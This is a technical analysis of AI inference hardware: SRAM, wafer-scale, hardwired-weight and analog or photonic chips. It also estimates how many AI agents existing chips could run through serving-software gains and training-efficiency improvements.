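The GB200 rack can perform 1,250 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory. This ratio limits performance when serving small groups of users, and it results from the design choice to keep a model's weights in separate memory chips. Some companies now run machines that keep the weights beside the arithmetic units. Other groups are trying to make multiplication more efficient by using electric currents or light, but most of their results come from laboratory chips and simulations. All of these approaches require new hardware, so none raises the output of a fixed stock of chips.

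### Weights kept in SRAM

Every processor contains some SRAM, a fast memory built from the same transistors as the arithmetic units. HBM is a type of DRAM, which sits on separate chips and stores each bit in one transistor and one capacitor. An SRAM bit usually takes six transistors, so SRAM takes more space and costs more per bit. But it sits next to the arithmetic units, and a chip can read thousands of small blocks of it at once.

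The largest SRAM machine is Cerebras's WSE-3, a single chip the size of a whole silicon wafer. *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026) lists it at 44 GB of SRAM and 21 PB/s of bandwidth, about 36 times the bandwidth of the GB200 rack. Cerebras advertises 125 PFLOP/s of 16-bit arithmetic, but that figure assumes the chip can skip seven of every eight operations because they involve zeros. For an ordinary model the rate is 15.6 PFLOP/s.

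A dense 16-bit model serving one user performs one operation per byte it reads. The WSE-3 becomes compute-bound above 0.74 operations per byte (its ridge point), so a single user is enough, whereas an H100 needs a batch of about 300. The Groq 3 LPX, a rack of 256 chips that together read 40 PB/s from 128 GB of SRAM, needs a batch of about four. NVIDIA unveiled it in March 2026, three months after licensing the technology from the startup Groq in a deal reportedly worth $20 billion (SiliconANGLE, *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon*, 2026).

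When Cerebras opened its service in August 2024, it advertised 1,800 tokens per second on Llama 3.1 8B and 450 on the 70B version. Willison (2024) got 1,833 from the public demo. The hardware's arithmetic rate would allow nearly a million tokens per second on the smaller model, but a single user cannot reach that speed because each token has to pass through the layers in order.

The main drawback of SRAM is its low capacity. A current GPU with eight stacks of HBM holds 288 GB, 6.5 times as much as the whole wafer. Kimi K2.6's weights would need 12 wafers, leaving 28 GB for KV caches, enough for about 100 conversations of 8,500 tokens or six of 128,500. Zhao and Liu (2026), in *Heterogeneous Computing*, report that a coding agent's context can quickly reach 300,000 tokens, and only two conversations of that length would fit. The 12 wafers would draw 300 kilowatts, compared with 120 for a GB200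 rack that has room for thousands of long conversations. Xie and colleagues estimate that the parts for one Cerebras system cost $450,000, so the parts for 12 would cost about $5.4 million.

Wafers are also hard to connect, because each has only 150 GB/s of external bandwidth. If K2.6's 93 MB of expert traffic per output token had to leave a wafer, the wafer's link could support only about 1,600 tokens per second. Each layer therefore has to stay on one wafer.

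Another company, d-Matrix, puts digital multipliers inside the SRAM, so the weights don't have to move. In *Inference Blindness*, mtrajan reports a speed of 30,000 tokens per second on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, at 2 milliseconds per token, but cites no test. The article lists 2 GB of SRAM per chip. At 8 bits per weight the model needs 70 GB, so that speed must come from at least 35 chips serving about 60 users at once.

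### Why DRAM gives more tokens per dollar

Davies and colleagues used LIMINAL, their formula for how long a decode step takes, to compare five kinds of memory on simplified chip designs. The table applies their chip specifications to Llama-405B at 8 bits. The last column covers one extra user with 128,000 tokens of context, whose cache takes about 34 GB.

| Memory | Capacity per chip | Bandwidth per chip | Time to read all of it | Chips to hold the weights | Chips per extra user |
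|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM3e | 96 GB | 4 TB/s | 24 ms | 5 | 0.35 |
| HBM4 | 192 GB | 18 TB/s | 11 ms | 3 | 0.2 |
| DRAM stacked on the processor | 36 GB | 30 TB/s | 1.2 ms | 12 | 0.9 |
| SRAM | 0.5 GB | 117 TB/s | 0.004 ms | 790 | 66 |
| Wafer-scale SRAM | 11 GB | 2,250 TB/s | 0.005 ms | 37 | 3 |

SRAM makes reading memory so fast that exchanges between chips take most of the time. For Llama-405B, these exchanges take 0.57 milliseconds per token, which limits one user to about 1,800 tokens per second. On a wafer, an exchange takes as little as 0.8 microseconds instead of 1.5, which raises the limit to about 3,300. For stacked DRAM, SRAM and wafers, Davies and colleagues estimate 1,500 to 2,800 tokens per second with long contexts, compared with 743 for HBM3e. They conclude that exceeding 10,000 tokens per second will require smaller models, shorter contexts or more tokens per forward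 pass.

An SRAM chip could read its entire memory 130 times in those 0.57 milliseconds, so most of its bandwidth goes unused. A DRAM chip takes much longer to read its memory, but it has room for many users' caches, so a large batch can share each read of the weights. On 128 HBM3e chips running Llama-70B with short contexts, slowing each user from 2,059 to 1,913 tokens per second raises tokens per watt nearly 30-fold. An SRAM system would need dozens of extra chips, all drawing power, for each additional user with a long context.

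For the same model and context, Davies and colleagues find that SRAM and wafer-scale chips produce nearly ten times fewer tokens per watt than DRAM designs at ordinary speeds. At speeds that HBM chips can barely reach, the wafer produces at least ten times more tokens per watt. The paper is inconsistent about long contexts. It concludes that SRAM and wafer-scale chips cannot serve even Llama-70B at 128,000 tokens, but elsewhere it reports high speeds for them at that length.

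Davies and colleagues work for NVIDIA, whose GPUs use HBM, and they calculated power from a simple model. But Xie and colleagues, who don't sell chips, describe the same tradeoff.

Stacked DRAM sits directly on top of the processor, and many short vertical connections give it 7.5 times the bandwidth of HBM3e. For Llama-405B, the study estimates that both stacked DRAM and HBM4 roughly double each user's speed and improve tokens per watt. The shorter path should also save energy. If stacking removed all the energy an HBM read spends crossing the processor, rereading a 128,000-token K2.6 cache would take about 0.14 J per output token instead of 0.39 J. However, stacked DRAM has lower capacity per chip and has to work on top of a hot processor.

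### Splitting each token between two machines

NVIDIA avoids part of the capacity problem by leaving the KV cache on GPUs. In its design, a Vera Rubin rack handles prefill and runs attention during decode, while the LPX racks run the experts and only have to hold the experts' weights. Every token crosses between the machines twice per layer. A model with 61 layers generating 400 tokens per second for each user therefore has about 20 microseconds for each crossing and the computation that follows it. Even at 4 bits, K2.6's weights would fill four LPX racks.

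NVIDIA claims that Vera Rubin with LPX racks delivers up to 35 times the throughput per megawatt of a GB200 rack at 400 tokens per second per user, for a model with 2 trillion parameters and 400,000 tokens of input. The ratio is so large partly because a GB200 rack produces very little at that speed. NVIDIA's revenue estimates suggest a smaller role for the SRAM in the LPX racks, because adding those racks only doubles revenue per megawatt, from up to 5 times that of the GB200 to up to 10 times.

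### Fast answers from ordinary GPUs

Software has closed some of the gap on existing chips. TileRT, a program for NVIDIA GPUs, compiles a model's whole decode phase into one kernel that keeps running on the GPU, so the CPU no longer launches thousands of kernels separately. In *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs?*, Shan, Nishball and Quilici (2026) independently tested it with GLM-5, a 744-billion-parameter model, at 8-bit precision on eight B200 GPUs. With 1,000-token prompts, one user received 494 tokens per second. The best results from conventional software were 136 at 8 bits and 256 at 4 bits.

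TileRT serves only one request at a time on all eight GPUs. With 8,000-token prompts, it processed 160 input and output tokens per second per GPU and generated 340 output tokens per second for its user. A GB300 system with 12 users processed 240 tokens per second per GPU and generated 154 per second for each user. TileRT therefore delivered 2.2 times the speed per user with a third less throughput per GPU, a much smaller loss for the speed gained than at the steep end of the usual tradeoff curve.

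The GPUs' memory bandwidth would allow about 1,500 tokens per second on GLM-5 without speculative decoding. Shan and colleagues point out that Cerebras serves a dense 70-billion-parameter model faster than any eight-GPU server could. Flexibility may matter more to most providers, though, because they can move GPUs between fast and slow service from hour to hour, while a company that buys dedicated fast chips has to guess in advance how many customers will pay for speed.

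A custom chip can also be faster without being so specialized. SemiAnalysis tested OpenAI's inference chip, Jalapeño, on DeepSeek-R1 and measured over 700 tokens per second for one user. Jalapeño also produced more tokens per megawatt than every other chip in the comparison, even though only the others used prediction heads to draft tokens.

### Weights fixed in the silicon

Taalas, a startup founded in Toronto in 2023, goes further than any SRAM machine by making the weights part of the chip's wiring. It stores them in mask ROM, a memory whose contents are permanently set during manufacturing. Co-founder Ljubisa Bajic told The Next Platform (*Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference*, 2026) that a single transistor can hold a 4-bit weight and perform its multiplication. A block of SRAM holds the KV cache and any small fine-tuning adapters.

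Taalas's first chip, HC1, has Llama 3.1 8B built in and draws about 200 watts. Taalas calls it a technology demonstrator and reports over 17,000 tokens per second per user, measured in its own laboratory. The company had to mix 3-bit and 6-bit weights, and Bajic concedes in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that this lowered quality. The next generation, HC2, will use standard 4-bit weights and hold about 20 billion parameters per chip.

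According to SiliconANGLE, Taalas said the HC1 runs 73 times as fast as NVIDIA's H200 on a tenth of the power. The comparison appears to be with an H200 giving one user its best speed, and the HC1's advantage is smaller against a fully loaded GPU. The HC1 uses 0.012 J per token, while the SIMPLE law gives about 0.095 J for the same model on a fully loaded H100, with 1,000 tokens in and 1,000 out. At that rate, an H100 drawing its full 700 watts would produce about 7,400 tokens per second. One HC1 therefore produces as many tokens as two or three fully loaded H100s, using an eighth of the energy per token. Some of this gain comes from the HC1's coarser weights.

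The table compares speeds for one user. The last column is the speed multiplied by the model's number of active parameters, which allows a rough comparison between models of different sizes.

| System | Model | Tokens/s | Who reported it | Weights used per second (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taalas HC1 | Llama 3.1 8B | 17,000 | Taalas | 136 |
| Cerebras, 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | 1,800 | Cerebras | 14 |
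| Cerebras, 2024 | Llama 3.1 70B | 450 | Cerebras | 32 |
| Eight B200s with TileRT | GLM-5 | 494 | Shan and colleagues | about 20 |
| Jalapeño | DeepSeek-R1 | over 700 | SemiAnalysis | 26 |

By this measure, the HC1 leads the others by a factor of 4 to 10, and only on the smallest model. For a large model, there are only simulated results. The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* reports about 12,000 tokens per second per user for DeepSeek-R1 spread over many chips, at 7.6 cents per million tokens. That speed allows 1.4 microseconds for each of the model's 61 layers, including the time to pass the token from card to card. The HC1 takes 1.8 microseconds per layer without leaving the chip, so the second-generation chip would have to be faster to match the simulation.

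Fixing the weights in silicon removes the weight traffic but leaves the KV cache, which has to fit in SRAM. The HC1 has 53 billion transistors, of which at least 8 billion hold weights. If all the others were SRAM, the chip could store 0.94 GB. Llama 3.1 8B caches 65,536 numbers per token, so at one byte each the chip could hold at most about 14,000 tokens of context, shared among all its users. The real limit must be lower because the chip also needs circuits to add up the products. K2.6 would need 50 HC2 chips for its weights. If each had 0.94 GB of SRAM, together they could hold the caches for 11 conversations of 128,500 tokens each.

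### How long a hardwired model has to last

Taalas built the HC1 for Llama 3.1, which was 19 months old when the company showed the chip in February 2026. Running a newer model requires new chips, although Taalas changes only two of the chip's hundred or more layers for each model and says it can turn a model's weights into working hardware in two months. A Taalas executive told The Next Platform that training a model costs about 100 times as much as having chips made for it.

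Suppose a hardwired chip serves a model for a tenth of the usual cost. Its advantage lasts until a newer model does the same work on ordinary chips at a tenth of the old cost. If prices for a fixed ability fall 13-fold a year, as Roodman estimated, that takes about 11 months, two of which pass before the hardware is ready. If they fall 40% a year, as Zhu found, it takes four and a half years.

The owner of a hardwired chip also has less time to earn back the purchase price than the owner of a GPU, which might work for five years and run dozens of models. Bajic claims that hardwired systems cost 20 times less to build. If that is right, a hardwired chip matches a GPU on hardware cost per token after three months of steady use, and after a year it is four times cheaper. For providers that already fill their GPUs, the saving is probably smaller and the break-even point later, since much of Taalas's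 advantage comes from comparison with GPUs serving one user at a time.

New versions of a model with the same architecture are probably the easiest to put on a chip. A buyer could plausibly order Kimi K2.5, K2.6 and K2.7-Code in turn and change only the weights. Kimi K3, with nearly three times as many parameters, would need about 140 chips instead of 50.

The Next Platform argues that major releases are coming further apart and that users grow attached to the models they know. Steady demand for an older model would suit hardwired chips. AMD completed its purchase of Taalas in November 2026 for about $2.9 billion, up to $1.4 billion of which depends on conditions (박, 2026, *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략*). It plans to combine Taalas's technology with its own GPUs. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, still expects GPUs to keep most of the market because they can run new models (권, 2026,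 *AMD, AI 추론용 맞춤칩 스타트업 '탈라스' 인수…엔비디아 추격*).

### Multiplying with currents, light and noise

K2.6 uses roughly 0.30 J per output token, of which about 0.14 J goes to arithmetic. A chip that did the arithmetic using no energy and changed nothing else would therefore cut the total by only about half.

Analog in-memory computing stores each weight as the electrical conductance of a memory cell. Inputs arrive as voltages, and the current through each cell is the product of its voltage and its conductance. Currents add on a shared wire, so the total current on that wire gives a sum of products without any weights being moved.

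Precision limits how much energy analog arithmetic can save. A current is a stream of separate electrons, and a count of N electrons fluctuates by about √N. 8-bit arithmetic must distinguish 256 levels, which takes on the order of 256², or 65,000, electrons. Cannell's figure is close to this and implies about 10^-15 J per multiplication. That is no better than the limit Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated for conventional chips, scaled to 8 bits. At 4 bits, a few hundred electrons are enough, and analog arithmetic could in principle use about 80 times less energy than that limit.

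Converting the results back to digital form uses up much of this advantage. A sum of 256 products of 4-bit numbers can take about 58,000 values, so recording it exactly requires 16 bits. In a converter limited by thermal noise, every extra bit quadruples the energy. Designers therefore use coarser converters, and the model has to tolerate the errors. In 2023, IBM researchers demonstrated an analog chip that performed up to 12.4 trillion operations per joule, about twice what the GB200 rack achieves at 4 bits. Five of these chips ran a speech recognition model with 45 million weights. At that density, K2.6 would need more than 100,000 chips.

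Attention is a further obstacle because it multiplies queries by keys, and both change with every token. Memory cells that hold fixed weights can't do this multiplication. In K2.6, analog cells could replace the weight arithmetic and weight reads, which together use about 0.08 J per output token.

Photonic chips multiply by passing light through a component that dims it according to a weight, and a detector adds up the light from many channels. The multiplication takes almost no energy, but electronics must convert each input to light and each result back to a digital number. In 2025, Lightmatter reported a photonic processor that performed 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second on about 80 watts, or 1.2 pJ per operation. An H100 at its peak rate uses about 0.7 pJ per operation. The models the photonic processor ran, for tasks such as image recognition, were tiny by current standards.

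Light may be more useful for moving data than for multiplying. Zhao and Liu expect future optical links to use less than 1 pJ per bit, compared with about 8 pJ for the links between A100s. This would directly save little energy for K2.6, whose traffic between GPUs takes only about 0.006 J per token. But low-energy links would let a processor use large amounts of memory outside its package, which would ease the capacity limit on SRAM machines.

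Probabilistic chips, which some companies call thermodynamic, have circuits that fluctuate randomly with thermal noise and settle into samples from a probability distribution that the programmer sets. These chips do little for a language model directly, since it draws only one random sample per token, after hundreds of billions of ordinary operations. Using them well requires a different kind of model that generates its output by repeated sampling. Extropic, a startup, estimated from simulations in 2025 that its design could match GPUs on a simple image-generation test with about 1/10,000 of the energy. Successive samples resemble one another, so the circuits need time to settle between samples, which reduces the gain on harder problems.

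Reversible logic uses digital signals, so it avoids converting between analog and digital. But its power supply has to switch the voltage gradually and recover the charge, and any energy lost there reduces the saving. In 2025 the startup Vaire Computing reported a test chip that recovered part of its switching energy. Its circuits were small and far simpler than a processor that could run a language model.

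## How many more workers software alone could run on the same chips

A company that buys none of this new hardware can still run more AI workers, either by serving its present models more efficiently or by replacing them with smaller models that do the same job.

### How many workers the chips could run now

Li and Bye based their October 2026 count of AI agents on projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from 2025 through 2027, because its supply limits how many AI chips manufacturers can build. They converted the memory into the equivalent number of NVIDIA GB300 GPUs, then multiplied by the number of agents one GB300 can run at once.

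For today's most capable models, the agents would work as many hours a week as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. At 4.2 full-time employees per agent, this is about 33 million to 170 million agents. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is cheaper to run, the estimate was 1.9 billion, which Stewart (2026) describes in *The Epoch Brief* as the upper bound.

Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that one GB300 runs 57.5 concurrent agents in Artificial Analysis's agent test. If Li and Bye used that result, the 1.9 billion agents in their estimate need about 33 million GPUs, and each GPU runs only one to five agents on the most capable models.

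The test replays recorded coding sessions. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*, it counts only periods when every agent has been active for at least 30 seconds. Forkast reports that the test lets servers use speculative decoding, reuse KV caches and separate prefill from decode. If the 1.9 billion comes from this test, it already includes much of what those techniques can add, so multiplying it by their gains would count them twice.

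The estimate assumes that every chip runs agents around the clock. Companies also need chips for training and research, and construction delays could leave some of the hardware uninstalled. When Li and Bye estimated revenue, they assumed that only 20% of the computing power serves paying customers. That share of the stock would run about 7 million to 34 million agents on the most capable models.

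Older chips add little to the total. An H200 runs 1.4 agents in the test and a GB300 runs 41 times as many, so counting GPUs without regard to their generation would greatly overstate the number of workers.

### A factor budget for one rack

No published estimate combines the possible software gains for a single model, so the budget here is a new calculation for Kimi K2.6 on the GB200 rack, with the same simplifications as the roofline figures. Each worker receives 35 tokens per second, so 1,000 tokens must take no longer than 28.6 seconds. The number of workers is the largest batch that meets this deadline.

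The starting point is a server as efficient as Epoch AI's calibration implies, with 65% of the rated arithmetic, 30% of the rated bandwidth and a delay of 5 milliseconds per pass. The budget covers two workloads:

- In the short workload, each request has 8,000 new input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. Arithmetic is the slower side, and the deadline requires 1.5 × B ÷ 0.65 + 5,000 to be at most 28,571 milliseconds. That allows about 10,200 workers.
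- In the long workload, each worker has about 128,500 tokens of context already in the cache, and the calculation counts only decode. After the fixed delay, 23.6 milliseconds remain for each pass, enough to read 4.1 TB. The weights take 0.5 TB of that and each worker's cache takes 4.2 GB, which leaves room for about 850 workers.

The table shows the number of workers after each change by itself, and then after the best combination.

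| Change | Workers, short | Workers, long |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10,200 | 850 |
| Full rated arithmetic and bandwidth | 15,700 (1.5×) | 3,070 (3.6×) |
| Speculative decoding, 3.4 tokens per pass | 10,100 (1.0×) | 1,880 (2.2×) |
| Weights in 2 bits instead of 4 | 10,200 (1.0×) | 910 (1.1×) |
| Half as many active parameters | 13,900 (1.4×) | 850 (1.0×) |
| KV cache in 4 bits instead of 8 | 10,200 (1.0×) | 1,700 (2.0×) |
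| Separate gains multiplied together | 2.1× | 17× |
| Best combination | 21,400 (2.1×) | 3,770 (4.4×) |

In the short workload, only changes that speed up or remove arithmetic add workers. A smaller cache and lower-precision weights do not help, because memory does not limit the rack's speed and the GB200 multiplies no faster in 2 bits than in 4. Speculation adds arithmetic, so it slightly reduces the number of workers. Two changes help, and their gains multiply because both shorten the arithmetic.

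In the long workload, memory reads take most of the time at first, so any change that reduces them adds workers. Once the reads take less time than the attention arithmetic, further cuts in memory traffic add no more workers. The best combination therefore gives 4.4× rather than 17×. It leaves out speculation, which would add arithmetic when arithmetic is already the limit, lowering the total to about 2,900 workers.

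Memory capacity also limits the number of workers. At full rated speed with an 8-bit cache, the rack could read enough for slightly more than 3,070 workers, but their caches would not fit in its 13.4 TB. SemiAnalysis notes that long conversations force servers to move some caches to ordinary memory or disks. This helps while an agent is waiting for a tool to finish, but not while the agent is writing, because the rack then needs the cache at every pass.

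Sparse attention could raise the number of workers further. If it cut both cache reads and attention arithmetic sevenfold but kept every cache entry in memory, the rack could run about 6,300 workers in the long workload with 4-bit caches and 2-bit weights. That is 7.4 times the starting number, and memory capacity is again the limit. Sparse attention requires a differently trained model, as does halving the active parameters.

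Reading new input reduces the gain. If an agent reads 6,400 new tokens, or 5% of its context, for every 1,000 it writes, the arithmetic per worker roughly doubles, and the best combination gives only 2 to 3 times as many workers as the starting point.

Real servers will not reach full rated speed, so these totals are ceilings. A reasonable estimate of the gain from better serving software is therefore 2× to 4× for a model like K2.6, and less for a provider that has already made many of these improvements. If this range held for the most capable closed models, the same chips could run roughly 70 million to 700 million agents instead of 33 million to 170 million.

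### How fast the cost of a fixed ability falls

Replacing the model could add more workers. The same chips could run 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, 11 to 58 times as many as on the most capable models. But DeepSeek V4 Pro is less capable, so this gain counts as software progress only when a model that needs as little compute can do what the best models do today.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues at MIT made the best attempt to separate such progress from cheaper hardware and thinner margins. They used the prices of open models, which any company can serve, so competition should push the lowest price close to the cost of running the model. They took all the prices in mid-2025, so models from different years ran on the same generation of data centers. A newer model that cost less at the same score therefore had to be more efficient.

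Their estimate of how fast prices fell depends on the method. When they followed the cheapest open model in each band of scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge, prices fell 7- to 28-fold a year, with a geometric mean of 11.8. A regression on all models that scored between 40 and 70 gave a 3- to 4-fold annual decline. They concluded that inference efficiency improves 3- to 10-fold a year, with considerable uncertainty.

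This rate overlaps with the factor budget. Gundlach and colleagues split the rate into two parts, fewer active parameters for a given quality and a lower cost per parameter. The budget already includes many of the techniques that lower the cost per parameter, such as speculative decoding, so a forecast that multiplied the rate by the budget would count those techniques twice.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives a similar range of 5- to 10-fold a year, though this includes gains from better hardware. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and that December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2 cost more per token, so the total cost fell only about threefold, or fivefold at an annual rate. Most of that gain would not appear in a count of workers, because it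 came from using fewer tokens per job.

### How price data mislead

The 13-fold annual fall in price that Roodman found reflects cheaper computing as well as better models. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that the price is falling six times faster than the price of compute. That comparison makes sense only on a logarithmic scale, and this implies that compute gets about 1.5 times cheaper each year. Dividing out the cheaper compute leaves about an 8.5-fold annual fall from everything else, including changes in profit margins.

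Competition can lower prices a great deal by cutting margins, but only until the margins are gone. When Gundlach and colleagues included closed models, they found much steeper falls in price, especially at high scores. They attribute the steepest published declines, of 100-fold to 1,000-fold a year, largely to competition and other causes unrelated to efficiency.

Benchmarks can also rank models correctly and still give a badly wrong rate of progress. Zhu built a scale of model capability from many benchmarks and checked the ten that link older models to newer ones. Six showed signs consistent with questions leaking into training data. Removing those six hardly changed the ranking of models (correlation 0.998), but under two of Zhu's three statistical treatments it lowered the estimated fall in price by 0.40 to 0.51 a year on a logarithmic scale. Zhu's main estimate, a fall of about 40% a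 year, is 0.51 on that scale.

The fall was also uneven. Half of it in Zhu's index happened in February and September 2025, in both months because cheap new models came out. The index did not fall between January and July 2026. A rate fitted to a short period therefore depends heavily on whether the period includes such a release.

Tracking the cheapest model at each score makes the rate faster still, because it selects models that do unusually well on that test for their price. Epoch AI notes that distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than in general use, where they are more brittle. This matters for worker counts because an agent must handle whatever comes up in a job that may take hours.

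If efficiency kept improving 3- to 10-fold a year, a model as cheap as DeepSeek V4 Pro would match today's best in roughly one to four years, and the same stock of chips could run 1.9 billion workers of that ability. Ten years at that rate would multiply efficiency by between 59,000 and 10 billion, but the price data don't show whether models can shrink that far.

### Forethought's twelve orders of magnitude

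Forethought approached the limit from the other end in its March 2025 note, by asking how good learning could become. It estimated that software could raise effective compute by about 12 orders of magnitude. Effective compute is the amount of computing that would have been needed to get the same result with older software. The estimate has four premises:

1. A human being's lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 operations.
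2. Training GPT-6, then unreleased, would take about 10^29 operations, if the step from GPT-4 to GPT-6 was as large as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4.
3. An operation in GPT-6 is as useful as one in the brain, so the brain learns about 10^5 times more efficiently.
4. The best possible learning process is 10^4 to 10^10 times more efficient than the brain's.

Together these give 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, and Forethought took the midpoint.

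All four premises concern training. The first depends on the brain's computing power, and uncertainty about that could move the figure by a factor of 100 either way. The second is an extrapolation of a trend. Forethought calls the third a rough guess, and GPT-6 might get more or less out of each operation than a brain does.

The fourth premise carries the most weight. Davidson and Houlden broke it into parts in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025):

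| Possible improvement on human learning | Factor |
|---|---|
| Far more training data for each parameter | 10 to 100,000 |
| Time spent only on relevant material | 3 to 10 |
| Better material | 3 to 300 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints, such as slow signals | 3 to 100 |
| Combining the traits that make some people more able | 3 to 10 |
| A better learning algorithm than evolution found | 3 to 30 |
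| Faster coordination than language allows | 3 to 10 |

Multiplied together, these gains come to 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden lowered the upper end to 10 because some of the gains may overlap. They also changed the starting point to a future AI that can fully automate AI research, trained with about 10^28 operations. They estimated that this AI would be 2 to 6 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain, which brings the total to 6 to 16.

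The largest single factor, and the easiest to check, comes from balancing a model's size against its training data. The brain has about 10^14 synapses and, at one data point a second, takes in about 10^9 in 30 years. A language model trained by the usual rule gets about 20 tokens per parameter. If that rule applied to the brain, a better-balanced model could match it with 10^4 to 10^5 times less training compute. At six operations per parameter for each training token, that model would have only 0.3 to 0.9 billion parameters. At 2 bits of fact per parameter, it could store at most about 0.2 GB. Nobody has shown that a human expert's abilities would fit in that, though they might, and Davidson and Houlden accept that the rule may not apply to the brain.

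### What training efficiency does for the number of workers

A company can use a gain in training efficiency to train a more capable model with the same compute, or an equally capable one with less. The same chips can run more workers only if the model becomes smaller or sparser at the same ability. Davidson and Houlden state that their estimate is of the room for more capable models at fixed training compute. They make no claim about how much compute it takes to run a model of a given ability.

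The 12 orders of magnitude cannot all translate into less computation per token. Kimi K2.6 uses about 830 billion operations per output token, including that token's share of the prompt processing, and dividing this by 10^12 leaves less than one operation.

Even a more careful conversion overestimates how much a model could shrink. If a developer shrinks the model and its training data together, training compute falls with the square of the model's size, so 12 orders of magnitude of training efficiency would shrink a trillion-parameter model by six, to a million parameters. At 2 bits each, those parameters could store about 200,000 ten-bit facts.

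Forethought cites Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that, in practice, a million-fold increase in effective compute might give 1,000 times as many copies of an AI, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. Half of the six orders of magnitude would then go into the number of workers.

Davidson and Houlden raise several objections to their own range. Much of it is guesswork, and the gains would be far larger than any seen so far. The best documented gain is a 100-fold reduction, over about three years, in the training compute needed to match GPT-2. The hardware that first trains such systems will also have its own constraints, such as slow access to memory, and software cannot redesign the chips, whereas evolution shaped the brain and its learning together.

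They also expect progress to be slower on a fixed stock of chips, because part of past progress came from researchers finding algorithms that work only at scales that were previously out of reach. In image recognition, efficiency is estimated to double every 16 months when the level of ability is held fixed, and every nine months when it is not. Experiments and training runs would also take chips away from the agents.

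Erdil and Barnett are more skeptical. Forethought reports that they doubt AI improving its own software could sustain a burst of progress for more than one order of magnitude. Even if they are right about this feedback loop, the best possible software could still be more than ten times better than today's.

### Which gains have a known ceiling

No scheduling can make a GB200 rack exceed its rated arithmetic, bandwidth or memory capacity. For a fixed model, the 2.1× and 4.4× in the budget are therefore upper limits for those two workloads, given the changes the budget allows. Exceeding them would require a different model that uses fewer operations or keeps less data.

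Some of those changes have limits. Adding experts to a mixture can cut the arithmetic on the weights by at most about half, if the fitted trend in training loss continues. A theorem sets a minimum size for a conversation's state, but that minimum is far below current sizes. At 280 KB for 128,500 tokens, a rack's HBM could hold about 48 million such conversations, compared with about 3,000 now.

There is no such figure for the size of the model itself. As Nesov argued in a discussion of model sizes, most of the cost of serving comes from active parameters and the KV cache per token, and total parameters matter much less. The counting bound limits only total parameters. The worker count depends most on the smallest amount of computation per token at which a model can still do the job, and no one has proven a useful lower bound on that amount.

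In the long workload, better serving of K2.6 might supply a factor of 4 toward Greenblatt's 1,000-fold increase. The remaining factor of 250 would have to come from the model, which would need about 130 million active parameters instead of 32 billion, with the cache and the attention arithmetic reduced in the same proportion. The chips that now support 33 million to 170 million agents would then run 33 billion to 170 billion.

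Epoch AI thinks models below some size probably cannot have strong general abilities as agents, however developers distill them, but it does not say what that size is. If it is near 10 billion active parameters, the gain from shrinking K2.6 is about threefold, and software could multiply the workers on the same chips by perhaps 10. If it is near 100 million, the multiplier is over 1,000.
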